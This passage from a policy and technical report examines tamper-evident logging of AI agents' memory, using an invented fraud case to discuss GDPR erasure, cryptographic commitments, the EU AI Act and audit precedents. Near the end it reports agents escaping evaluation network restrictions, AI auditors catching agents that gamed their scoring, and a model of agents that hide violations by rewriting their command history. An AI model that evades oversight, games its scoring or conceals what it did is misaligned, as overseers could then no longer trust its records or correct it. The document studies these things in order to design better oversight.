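Review can also fail when a person does look. In the Alder case, an employee saw the warning on 12 June and dismissed it. The furniture maker would probably gain more from having a second person check the first payment to any new account than from having someone skim the whole log.

### Questions the record does settle

An operator might object that a record with all these gaps isn't worth keeping. But many disputes turn on plainer facts than why a model chose an action. A complete and unaltered record would answer these questions about the July payment without a rerun or a judgement about the agent's reasons:

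- Was account 9052 in memory before the payment, or did someone add it afterwards?
- Which session saved it, and what had the agent read by then?
- Was the entry in the prompt when the agent paid?
- Did the harness display a warning, and who dismissed it?
- What spending limits and instructions did the agent have at the time?
- Which other payments did the agent make with that entry in its prompt?
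- When did the owner delete the entry, and had Alder already complained?

The third question is especially useful when the answer is no. If the entry had never been in any prompt, the investigator could rule it out and look at the invoice or the spreadsheet instead. The log can also establish some causes. Wang and colleagues note that if the harness automatically starts a step in response to an event, such as an invoice arriving, it can record that link directly.

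The answer to the sixth question is a list of payments the owner can check immediately, before anyone knows what caused the first loss. If the dispute depends on the cause, the investigator will need the exact prompt, the tool results and the model version to rerun the session. A record of only the agent's actions would not include them.

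## Deletion, privacy and confidentiality

The prompt an investigator needs for a rerun may contain personal data about people not involved in the dispute. An append-only log keeps that data indefinitely, but data protection law gives people a right to have some of it erased.

Suppose Nadia Clarke, an upholsterer who works from home, did one job for the furniture maker in February. Her invoice gave her home address, 14 Mill Lane, and the agent saved it as a memory entry. Consolidation later carried it into two summaries. One repeats the address, and the other reads "Collect chairs from Clarke's house, opposite Mill Lane school." Clarke has stopped trading by September and asks the owner to erase her address.

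### What the GDPR requires

The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Britain's version began with the same text. Article 5 allows the furniture maker to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation), and to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The maker must also be able to show that it complies, which is a reason to keep good records. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, a law firm's summary of advice from Spain's data protection regulator, notes that an agent's logs can show where personal data came from, how the agent used it and how long the operator may keep it, but only if the operator designs them to.

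Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. Clarke's best ground is that the furniture maker no longer needs her address for the purpose it had in February. Two of the exceptions to this right let the furniture maker keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, and data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. Tax rules may require it to keep Clarke's invoice, and its dispute with the bank is a good reason to keep the 12 June email about Alder. But each exception applies only as far as the processing is necessary, so keeping the invoice in the accounts doesn't justify leaving the address where the agent can retrieve it.

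A law that required agent logs would create a legal duty to keep data, which could defeat requests like Clarke's. Unless the law specified which data operators had to keep and for how long, each request could lead to a dispute about what was necessary.

### Regulators on append-only records

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed the conflict in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the furniture maker would. But the EDPB expects such an organisation to assess whether it needs a blockchain, and suggests that the same safeguards could help.

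It doesn't allow an operator to use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, or to assume that the lifetime of the ledger is an acceptable retention period. If nobody planned for deletion, the operator may have to delete the whole chain. The furniture maker might then have to destroy its evidence about Alder to remove Clarke's address.

The EDPB mainly advises storing personal data outside the blockchain and putting only a proof of the data's existence on the chain. It is less clear about which proofs are acceptable. In one passage it recommends a hash made with a secret key, but in another it advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in hashed form, because erasure requests are then hard to grant. The safest course for an operator that uses a public blockchain is to publish only the root of its Merkle tree. In its report on the public consultation (2026),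 the EDPB defends its preference for blockchains that restrict who can take part, on the grounds that they make responsibilities easier to assign.

An outside witness probably has fewer duties than the operator. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A bank that keeps the furniture maker's checkpoints for its own purposes cannot realistically identify Clarke from a root hash. If a company stores the checkpoints on the furniture maker's behalf, the test instead considers whether the furniture maker could identify Clarke. The draft could still change. According to SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026), the consultation ran until 30 October.

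### Following Clarke's request

The owner could delete the February entry in seconds, but the address would remain elsewhere. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that rights of access, correction and erasure can extend to an agent's logs as well as its memories. The table shows where the address appears in the furniture maker's records.

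| Where the address is | How the owner can find it | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| February memory entry | Search for "14 Mill Lane" | Delete it |
| Summary that repeats the address | The same search, or lineage | Rewrite it without the address |
| Summary that mentions the school | Lineage | Rewrite it, since it still identifies her house |
| Search index | Identifiers of the three entries | Delete the old numerical representations and index the new text |
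| Log and saved prompts | Logged writes, consolidations and retrievals | Erase the text but keep the record that an event happened |
| Backups | Identifiers of the erased items | Erase the copies, or make them unreadable |
| Copies held by the model provider or a second writer | Session identifiers | Have them erased, unless the holder has its own legal reason to keep them |
| Witness's checkpoints | No address to find | Nothing |

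Lineage is most useful for the third row, because a text search for the address would miss the school. It would help less after a consolidation that rewrote the whole store, because somebody would have to read every new entry.

The lineage record itself contains personal data. It may show when Clarke's invoice arrived, which entries came from it and which payments relied on them. In MemLineage's format, it would also include a hash of the invoice. Deleting the whole record would protect Clarke's privacy better but could weaken security. Because MemLineage treats entries with no recorded parents as trusted, a rewritten summary could lose its warning that the details came from an unverified email. The owner should therefore keep a placeholder that records the erased parent's trust level but not its text.

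Saved prompts are a harder problem, because once the owner removes Clarke's address from a prompt, a rerun no longer starts from exactly what the agent read. This would probably make no difference for the Alder payment, but it could be decisive in a dispute about a delivery to Mill Lane.

Many organisations struggle to delete data from much simpler systems. The EDPB (2026) reports that some of the 764 organisations that answered a review by European regulators used weak anonymisation in place of deletion. CADE Project's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure* adds that organisations had trouble deleting data from backups. If the furniture maker restores an August backup in October, Clarke's address will return unless the software repeats every deletion made since August. The list of deletions should refer to records by identifier, since listing the erased addresses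 would preserve them.

A deletion marker such as MemLineage's tombstone can stop the agent from retrieving an entry, but it leaves the text in place. That may be enough for a correction, since the EDPB accepts that a later record can sometimes correct an earlier one by cancelling it. For an erasure, the owner must also remove the text, and the techniques below differ in what they leave behind.

### Salted hashes

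A log can hold a hash of each memory entry and leave the text in a separate store where the owner can delete it. The Merkle tree depends only on the hashes, so every inclusion and consistency proof still works after the deletion. However, if the deleted entry was just an address or account number, someone could recover it by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. Britain has roughly 30 million addresses, and a modern graphics card could hash them all in less than a second.

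The remedy is the random value that Rampalli recommends, known as a salt:

c = H(salt || address)

A secret 32-byte salt makes guessing the address infeasible, because an attacker would have to try every address with each of 2^256 possible salts. To prove later which address the entry recorded, the furniture maker reveals the address and the salt, and the auditor recalculates c. To erase the address, the furniture maker destroys both.

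Each field needs its own salt, because two entries with the same salt and the same address would have the same hash, and a reader could tell that they concerned the same person. The salt also has to stay secret, because an attacker who had it could try the 30 million addresses again. Websites often store salts beside their password hashes, but those salts are meant to slow down attacks on many passwords at once.

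After the erasure, the log still shows that the agent saved something at a certain time. The EDPB considers the hash personal data while the original and the salt exist. Once the operator destroys the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the address, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. Without the salt, the operator also can't use the hash to check whether a copy of the text from elsewhere is genuine.

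The EDPB also describes a stronger option, a "perfectly hiding" commitment. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and a salted hash is a simple example. One well-known scheme that hides its contents perfectly is the Pedersen commitment:

C = g^m × h^r

Here m is the address written as a number, r is a secret random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. Every possible address has a value of r that gives the same C, so once the owner destroys m and r, no one can work out which address was in the log, even with unlimited computing power.

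However, anyone who could calculate the power to which g must be raised to give h could open C as a different address, and a large quantum computer could do that. Clarke's privacy would survive such an attack, but the log would no longer prove what it originally recorded. Salted hashes don't depend on this calculation being difficult, so they may suit a log better when its main purpose is to provide evidence.

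*Mandato* uses commitments for the sensitive details of each tool call, so an operator can disclose those details later without filling the log with personal data.

### Destroying the key

The software could instead encrypt each memory entry with its own key and store the keys separately. To erase an entry, the owner destroys its key. This method is especially useful for backups, because every copy of the encrypted text becomes unreadable at once, including copies the owner has forgotten. It fails if a backup also contains the key.

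Clarke's address appears in three entries, so the owner would have to destroy three keys. If one of those entries also listed nine other suppliers, their details would become unreadable too. Encrypting each person's details separately would avoid this, but the software would first have to identify whose data each phrase contained, and it might miss a phrase like "opposite Mill Lane school".

After an operator destroys the key, the encrypted text remains, and the EDPB still treats it as personal data. The EDPB warns that even excellent encryption will eventually fail if the operator keeps the data forever. An operator should therefore delete the encrypted text wherever it can, and rely on key destruction for the copies it can't reach.

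In aiAuthZ, Kodathala uses the term "crypto-erasure" slightly differently. When a record reaches the end of its retention period, the software clears the encrypted contents, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the log, but never deletes the row. The hash chain covers a hash of the contents and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted text, so the chain still verifies.

The paper doesn't describe destroying a key, and because one master key protects all the sensitive fields, destroying it would make everybody's sensitive data unreadable. If an old backup still contains Clarke's encrypted address, the gateway can still decrypt it. The hash of the contents also remains, and Kodathala describes no salt for it. An attacker might recover a short message in a standard form by guessing, though a long, unusual one would be hard to guess. Separate keys and salted hashes would fix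 both problems without changing the rest of the design.

### Removing part of a signed entry

Erasing only the address from a signed entry normally invalidates the signature. A redactable signature lets the owner remove chosen parts and still show who signed the rest. In a simple version, the software splits Clarke's entry into fields for her name, address, job and invoice date. It calculates a salted hash of each field and signs the list of hashes. To erase the address, the owner deletes that field and its salt but leaves its hash in the list. An inspector can recalculate the other three hashes and verify the signature.

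The same feature could help a dishonest owner. If the log entry for 12 June had a field for "employee dismissed the warning", the owner could redact it and blame a privacy request. The writer should therefore specify at signing which fields anyone may later remove. The log should also record each redaction, who requested it and the legal ground. Some redactable signatures hide that anything is missing, which may be useful for sharing medical records with researchers, but redactions in an audit log need to be visible.

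### Showing less to an auditor

Salted fields also allow selective disclosure, in which the operator shows a reader some fields and withholds others. The bank could check the account number and time in the June entry without learning the price of Alder's timber. Selective disclosure limits who can read the data but doesn't erase it, because the owner keeps the full entry. The bank could see that hidden fields existed and ask about them, which makes it harder for the owner to present only favourable evidence.

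A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. It lets someone verify that a statement about hidden data is true without seeing the data. The furniture maker could prove to its insurer that the account paid on 3 July matched one in a memory entry written before that date, without revealing the account number.

1. The furniture maker and the insurer agree on the exact statement and express it as a calculation.
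2. The furniture maker runs the calculation on the hidden entry, the payment record and the inclusion proof.
3. Its software produces a proof that the calculation succeeded.
4. The insurer checks that proof against the log's root and the commitment to the payment.

Zero-knowledge proofs work well for exact comparisons, but it would be much harder to write a calculation for whether the June email gave the agent a good reason to trust the new account. They also can't assure Clarke that her address is gone, because nobody can prove from the log that no other copy exists. Once the owner has erased the address, the furniture maker can't make any new proof that depends on it.

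### Memory that nobody can overwrite

*On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025) proposes a memory without deletion, in which new knowledge adds to the old and never replaces it. Each memory and reasoning step goes into a Merkle tree whose root is on a public blockchain. Encryption controls who can read which parts, and zero-knowledge proofs let the agent show that a record exists without revealing it.

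Wright worries that an AI system can change its answer after an update and leave no way to recover the basis for the earlier one. A good argument for strictness is that anyone who can erase records for privacy can also erase them to hide evidence. Wright's rule would prevent the owner from removing the dismissed warning, whatever reason the owner gave.

The owner also could not grant Clarke's request, because restricting access to her encrypted address would not erase it, and destroying the key would make part of a memory meant to be permanent unreadable. Wright derives the keys from exchanges between two parties, so each party might be able to recreate a key until that party destroyed its own secret.

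Wright also describes agents that "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history". A permanent record supports only the last of these claims, because a false entry, such as the fraudster's account, would still be false. To prevent hallucination and fabrication, Wright proposes replacing the neural networks at the core of the agent with a machine that follows fixed rules. That excludes the language-model agents that companies use. For those agents, an operator can keep most of the evidential benefit by making the hashes permanent and the text erasable.

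### Trade secrets, surveillance and theft

The furniture maker's log would also contain commercial information, such as supplier prices, customer lists and perhaps furniture designs. EU and British law protect such information as a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the owner would want an auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and to see only the relevant fields. The harness vendor may have secrets too, because a full prompt includes the vendor's standing instructions. A court or an independent reviewer could inspect these instructions privately, but the bank might then have to rely on the reviewer's description of them.

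Even hashes can reveal how busy a business is. If the software publishes a checkpoint after every 100 events, a competitor can count the checkpoints. Publishing at a fixed time each day reveals less, as long as a private witness holds the entry count.

The log would record employees as well as the agent, and could show who dismissed each warning and how long each person took to respond. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish regulator AEPD, addresses this risk. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* reports that the AEPD calls agents' operational logs "shadow memory" and warns of "hyper-surveillance" and misuse by authorised staff.

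A supporter of logging could reply that nobody can be held responsible for dismissing the June warning without a record of who did it. That justifies recording a name, but not letting a manager browse the log to compare employees. The log could identify staff by code, with an outside party holding the list of names until there is a dispute. The system should also record who reads the log. *Mandato* attaches a declared purpose to every record, which would help an auditor spot improper use but can't stop anyone from reading the record.

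A complete memory log would also be valuable to thieves. Much of its content already exists in the mailbox and the accounts, but the log gathers it in one place and can preserve messages that the owner has deleted elsewhere. Encryption protects the log if a thief steals only the database, but not if the thief takes over the machine that holds the key, which in aiAuthZ is the gateway.

Holding less text is the most reliable protection. The furniture maker could keep hashes for years but delete prompts and memory contents much sooner, except where a dispute or legal duty requires keeping them. If the Alder fraud came to light after the deletion, an investigator could still establish that the agent saved an entry on 12 June, but would need the salt and someone else's copy of the entry to prove which account it named.

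## What laws and standards require now

In December 2026, no law requires the furniture maker to log what its agent remembers. Tax and company law require it to keep Alder's invoices, but not the agent's prompts, memory entries or hashes. The closest general rule is the EU's AI Act, whose logging duties start in December 2027 and would not cover an agent that only pays invoices. Older rules for stockbrokers, drug makers and airlines are stricter in several respects, and regulators have enforced them for decades.

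### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets out logging duties for "high-risk" systems in three articles. The European Commission's *Article 12* covers design and requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after sale, and monitor it in use.

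The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act cover log retention. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, has the same duty (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

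Each duty covers only the logs that a company controls, so two companies may hold different parts of one agent's history, and these articles don't require them to combine the parts. The six-month minimum is also much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic guarantees to keep most past versions of a memory. If an agent with a high-risk use relied on those versions for its Article 12 logs, someone would have to export them or keep them longer.

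### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. It can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. An agent can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. This applies if the product needs an independent safety assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it.

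Paying suppliers is on neither list. If the furniture maker also let its agent rank job applicants, that would normally make the system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. The Act would apply to a British business only if it had a connection to the EU, such as using the rankings to hire staff for a workshop in Ireland.

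### What the Act leaves out

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't mention tamper evidence, memory or lineage. Article 12 does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a regulator could argue that an agent that rejects applicants because of saved notes must log when it retrieved those notes. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, which could cover memory poisoning. But Article 15 wouldn't give an inspector a way to detect that the operator had rewritten the log.

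A company that breaks its logging duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the three logging articles.

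High-risk systems put on the market before those dates will be exempt from the Act unless their designs change significantly, and later units of the same type and model will share the exemption. An agent launched in November 2027 could avoid the logging duties for years while its memory changed every day, unless regulators treated the new memory as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs have not changed.

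The rules for products could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may then limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19. Machinery has moved to its own regulation, which must incorporate matching requirements by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order a company under its supervision to retain all the data the office considers necessary for checking compliance, and this power does not depend on the delayed dates. The office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so an order could cover the memory of an agent sold by OpenAI or Anthropic. It would not apply to the furniture maker, which is an ordinary customer, and it could not restore memory entries that had already expired.

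Banks and other financial firms have stricter duties now. Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024) reproduces an EU rule, separate from the AI Act, that requires them to decide which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to secure them. The full rule also calls for protection against tampering and deletion, and for measures to detect when logging fails. It covers a bank's computer systems generally, so it would apply to an AI agent even though it doesn't mention agents. It doesn't require lineage tracking or an outside witness.

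### The unfinished logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 omits. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Following a European standard is voluntary. A company that does so can benefit from a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, but only after the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal.

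National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The final draft entered its approval stage on 28 August 2026, and Zhao found the European standard listed as "Under Approval" in late September. Neither full text is public, and the free preview of the international draft contains only its cover and copyright pages.

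StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says that the standard covers common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, for use alongside a risk management system. *EU AI Act* (2025), published by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft in more detail. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention trigger logging. Entries include errors, attempts to recover from them, times and component identifiers. The operator's internal rules determine who may read, write or delete logs, and the draft doesn't impose a fixed format.

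The draft also links log entries to data flows, which could support a lineage record. It requires outsiders who receive logs to protect the logs' integrity. VDE's summary doesn't mention agent memory, hash chains or outside witnesses. The full draft may cover them, and the final version may differ. For now, a company preparing for December 2027 can't assume that compliance with these standards would let an outsider detect a rewritten log.

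### The IETF draft on agent identity

The clearest demand for tamper evidence is in a technical draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission to act. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group adopted the draft and in September replaced it with its own version, AIMS (AI Identity Management System).

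In the July draft, Kasselman and colleagues state that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The capitalized "MUST" marks a requirement for following the specification, not a legal duty. The draft requires at least seven fields in each audit record but leaves each operator to decide how long to keep the records. The table applies those fields to the Alder payment.

| Minimum field | Possible entry for 3 July |
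|---|---|
| Verified identifier of the agent | The invoice agent |
| Person or system it acts for | The furniture maker's owner |
| Tool or resource | The bank's payment service |
| Action requested and decision | Make a payment: allowed |
| Time and a reference linking related records | 3 July, with a transaction number |
| Risk assessment that influenced the decision | No risk flagged |
| Any withdrawal of access, and why | None |

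Account 9052 isn't in the table. Zhao points out that the minimum fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a software security organisation, does ask operators to log these details in its list of agent security risks. The AIMS fields also leave out the memory entries that the agent retrieved and their sources. The furniture maker could have a compliant, unaltered log and still be unable to show where the money went or why.

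The draft is stronger on approvals. It requires each approval to be tied to a grant from a separate authorisation server, so a click in the agent's own interface isn't enough. In Zhao's invented law-firm case, a user confirms an email in the chat window, but the server has no matching grant. The email looks approved in the agent's log, but the server's complete log proves that it broke the firm's policy. An outside company running such a server for the furniture maker could act as a second writer for approvals of new bank details.

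Related drafts are less mature. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents per customer, but its monitoring section was still unwritten in the August version. A separate individual draft at the IETF proposes an auditing architecture that would use records from several systems to connect an agent's intent, delegated authority and actions.

### Duties in the United States

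No general federal statute requires a business to log its agent's memory, and the AI AGENT Act discussed earlier is only a bill. NIST can't impose such a duty on private companies.

NIST's recent drafts also don't cover agent records. Its July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later. As Zhao notes, the documentation therefore has no defined place for approval steps or the rules controlling an agent's actions. An August draft deals with evaluation. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for advice on how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, but it did not set a standard.

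The US government sets stricter rules for its own computers. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires federal systems in the highest impact category to protect the integrity of audit records with cryptography and store them on a separate system. These controls would apply to the audit records of an agent running on such a system, but would cover the agent's memory store only if the agency chose to extend them.

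State laws cover particular uses of AI. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. If an agent screened applicants using saved notes, those notes could fall under this rule. But the rule doesn't require a way to detect changes to the data.

American courts can also penalise a company that loses evidence. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, which could include an agent's memory. A federal court may presume that lost records were unfavourable only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. In a case like Alder's, the duty to preserve records might begin in August, after the important entries had been merged or had expired.

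### Stockbrokers: SEC Rule 17a-4

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has stricter rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists records they must create, including the terms and time of each order. Rule 17a-4 governs how they preserve these and other records, including business messages. They must keep most of them for three or six years.

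From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Many therefore kept a separate archive just for compliance. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm keep records in an ordinary system if a complete, time-stamped audit trail shows every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where there is one, and allows the firm to recreate the original.

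That alternative would suit agent memory fairly well. The furniture maker could merge the Alder entries on 30 June as long as it could still recover the March and June originals. But the rule doesn't require hash chains or outside checkpoints, so a regulator still has to trust that the firm's system records changes accurately.

A broker writes and keeps its own records, and the SEC, industry regulators and state authorities can demand copies. A senior executive or an outside company must also promise in writing to supply the records if the broker doesn't. This prevents the broker from withholding its records, but it doesn't prove that they are complete.

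Failing to keep a required record is a violation even if no customer loses money. In September 2022, 16 financial firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in penalties because employees had discussed business in text messages that the firms didn't keep. The messages weren't in the official archives and came to light when the firms collected messages from a sample of employees' personal devices. An inspector would need a similar search to find notes an agent kept outside its official memory.

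### Drug makers: 21 CFR Part 11

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Part 11 in 1997 so that companies could replace paper records and handwritten signatures with electronic ones. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as the test results for a batch of tablets. The company's own software writes an audit trail, which must record the time of each entry, change and deletion without hiding the earlier value. FDA inspectors can review and copy the trail.

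Part 11 requires more of signatures than the SEC's rule does. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record. It need not be cryptographic, since a user name and password can be enough within a controlled system. It must belong to an individual person, so an agent could enter a test result, but a person would have to sign for it.

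If records are missing or false, the FDA can issue a warning letter, block imports or treat the drugs as adulterated, even without proof that the drugs are defective. In 2013 the drug maker Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million to settle the charges and related claims.

The FDA also softened Part 11 in 2003. After companies complained that the rule was costly and hindered new technology, the agency said it would generally not enforce some provisions, including the specific audit-trail requirement, while it reconsidered the rule. Companies still had to meet the underlying record-keeping rules. A law on agent memory could draw the same complaints if it applied equally to trivial and important entries.

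### Airlines: flight recorders

A flight recorder differs from the other two precedents because the people under investigation don't write the record. One device records data from the aircraft's sensors, and another records cockpit sound. In the United States, modern airliners must record at least 88 types of flight data and keep the latest 25 hours. Cockpit recorders have generally kept two hours, but a 2024 law requires a move to 25. The crew must keep the cockpit recorder running from the checks before engine start to the final checks at the end of the flight.

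Accident investigators take the flight recorders and read them directly, so they don't rely on the airline for a copy. Access is otherwise limited. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit audio and restricts the use of the recording in lawsuits, though the board can release relevant parts of a transcript. The aviation regulator doesn't use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. These limits would be a useful model for logs that record employees as well as agents.

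An airliner with a broken recorder may fly for only a short, approved period before repair. If data are missing after an accident, investigators turn to radar, air traffic recordings and wreckage, and don't presume that the airline was at fault. Even an independent recorder can miss the events that matter most. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio of the accident. In the Jeju Air crash in South Korea that December, both recorders stopped about four minutes before impact.

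An agent has no sensor that measures what it remembers the way an altimeter measures height. The nearest equivalent is a recorder between the harness and the model, like the one Dai and colleagues tested.

### The rules against the four-part requirement

The table compares these rules with the four parts of the proposed requirement. Its entry for ISO/IEC 24970 relies on VDE's summary of the 2025 draft.

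| Rule | 1. Does the writer sign each entry? | 2. Can an inspector detect later changes? | 3. Does each entry name its sources? | 4. Can an outsider check without trusting the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | No | No, they require logging and retention only | No, only general traceability | No |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Not mentioned | Unclear, though it includes access controls | Partly, through links to data flows | Not mentioned |
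| AIMS | No, but each record names a verified agent | Yes for audit records, but not for the memory store | No | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | No, but the audit trail names people who make changes | Yes, or the storage prevents changes | No | Partly: regulators can get the records, but rely on the firm's system |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Only where another rule requires a signature, and only by a person | Yes, through the audit trail | No | Partly: inspectors can copy the records, but rely on the company's system |
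| Flight recorders | No, the device is the writer | Partly, through sealed hardware and physical examination | Yes for flight data, which come from known sensors | Yes, investigators read the device themselves |

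## Costs, incentives and the design of a rule

None of the rules in that table meets all four parts of the requirement, so a rule that did would add costs. It would also change how agents and operators behave, because someone might check the record.

### What the records would cost

Computation and storage are cheap, but an operator would also have to manage signing keys (issue and replace them, and cancel any that leak), connect the recorder to its agents, and pay people to read what it records. A detailed log gives opponents in a lawsuit more records to demand.

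The table gives an illustrative estimate of yearly costs for two operators. A wholesaler runs 50 agents that each save 200 memory entries a day. If each save comes with nine other events, such as retrievals and tool calls, the log grows by 100,000 events a day. The furniture maker's single agent produces 2,000 log entries a week.

The figures for processing time (48 microseconds per event), record size (512 bytes) and anchoring cost ($2.30 per 100,000 events) come from *Agent Flight Recorder*. The rest are assumptions: staff cost $75 an hour, storage costs 30 cents per gigabyte per year, each event comes with 20 kilobytes of saved prompt text, and staff spend two minutes on each event in a random 0.1% sample.

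| Cost | Basis | Wholesaler | Furniture maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 29 minutes and 5 seconds of processing a year | Under $1 | Under $1 |
| Storage | One year of records and prompts | $225 | Under $1 |
| Anchoring | Layer-2 network, 100 events per batch | $840 | $2 |
| Key management | 4 hours and 1 hour a month | $3,600 | $900 |
| Integration | 160 hours and 40 hours, spread over three years | $4,000 | $1,000 |
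| Audit labour | 100 entries a day and 2 entries a week | $91,250 | $260 |
| Total | | About $99,900 | About $2,160 |

Audit labour makes up 91% of the wholesaler's total cost. Even if its staff read only ten entries a day, their labour would cost more than everything else combined. For the furniture maker, integration and key management are the largest costs, and they would be about the same if its agent did half as much work. A rule that ignored size would therefore cost small operators more per payment.

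Well-organised records take less work to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests on synthetic data, searching structured records for safety-check decisions returned only relevant results, whereas about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

AI can do much of the reading, but that also costs money. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments to examine. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) adds that the AI analysts repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete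 data.

False alarms also take up people's time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of cases where agents had gamed their scoring. The auditors also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, and a person would have to sort through all 5,000 alerts.

The table leaves out legal exposure because it could be a cost or a saving. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) argues that the first question in a contested deal is who authorised it and within what limits. Good records could win the furniture maker its case against the bank, but it could lose if they show the dismissed warning. Encryption offers limited protection. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so an operator can open three events without exposing the rest. But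 if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can open every event in it.

### Why more audits can leave violations better hidden

Because review is expensive, an overseer might prefer to audit rarely and punish severely. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies when this would work on an AI agent that can tamper with evidence. In its economic model, the agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the latter, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history. The provider sets the chance of an audit and the penalty, which it builds into the agent's training objective.

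A simplified version shows how these choices interact. The agent's payoff from a violation is:

G − c − (p × d × S)

G is the gain from the violation, c is the cost of hiding it, p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the audit finds surviving evidence, and S is the penalty. The authorised action yields 0. Suppose S = 20 and an agent can either commit the violation openly (c = 0, d = 1) or hide the evidence (c = 2, d = 0.25).

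| Agent and choice | Payoff with 10% audits | Payoff with 30% audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 3, open violation | 1 | −3 |
| Gain of 3, hidden violation | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gain of 10, open violation | 8 | 4 |
| Gain of 10, hidden violation | 7.5 | 6.5 |

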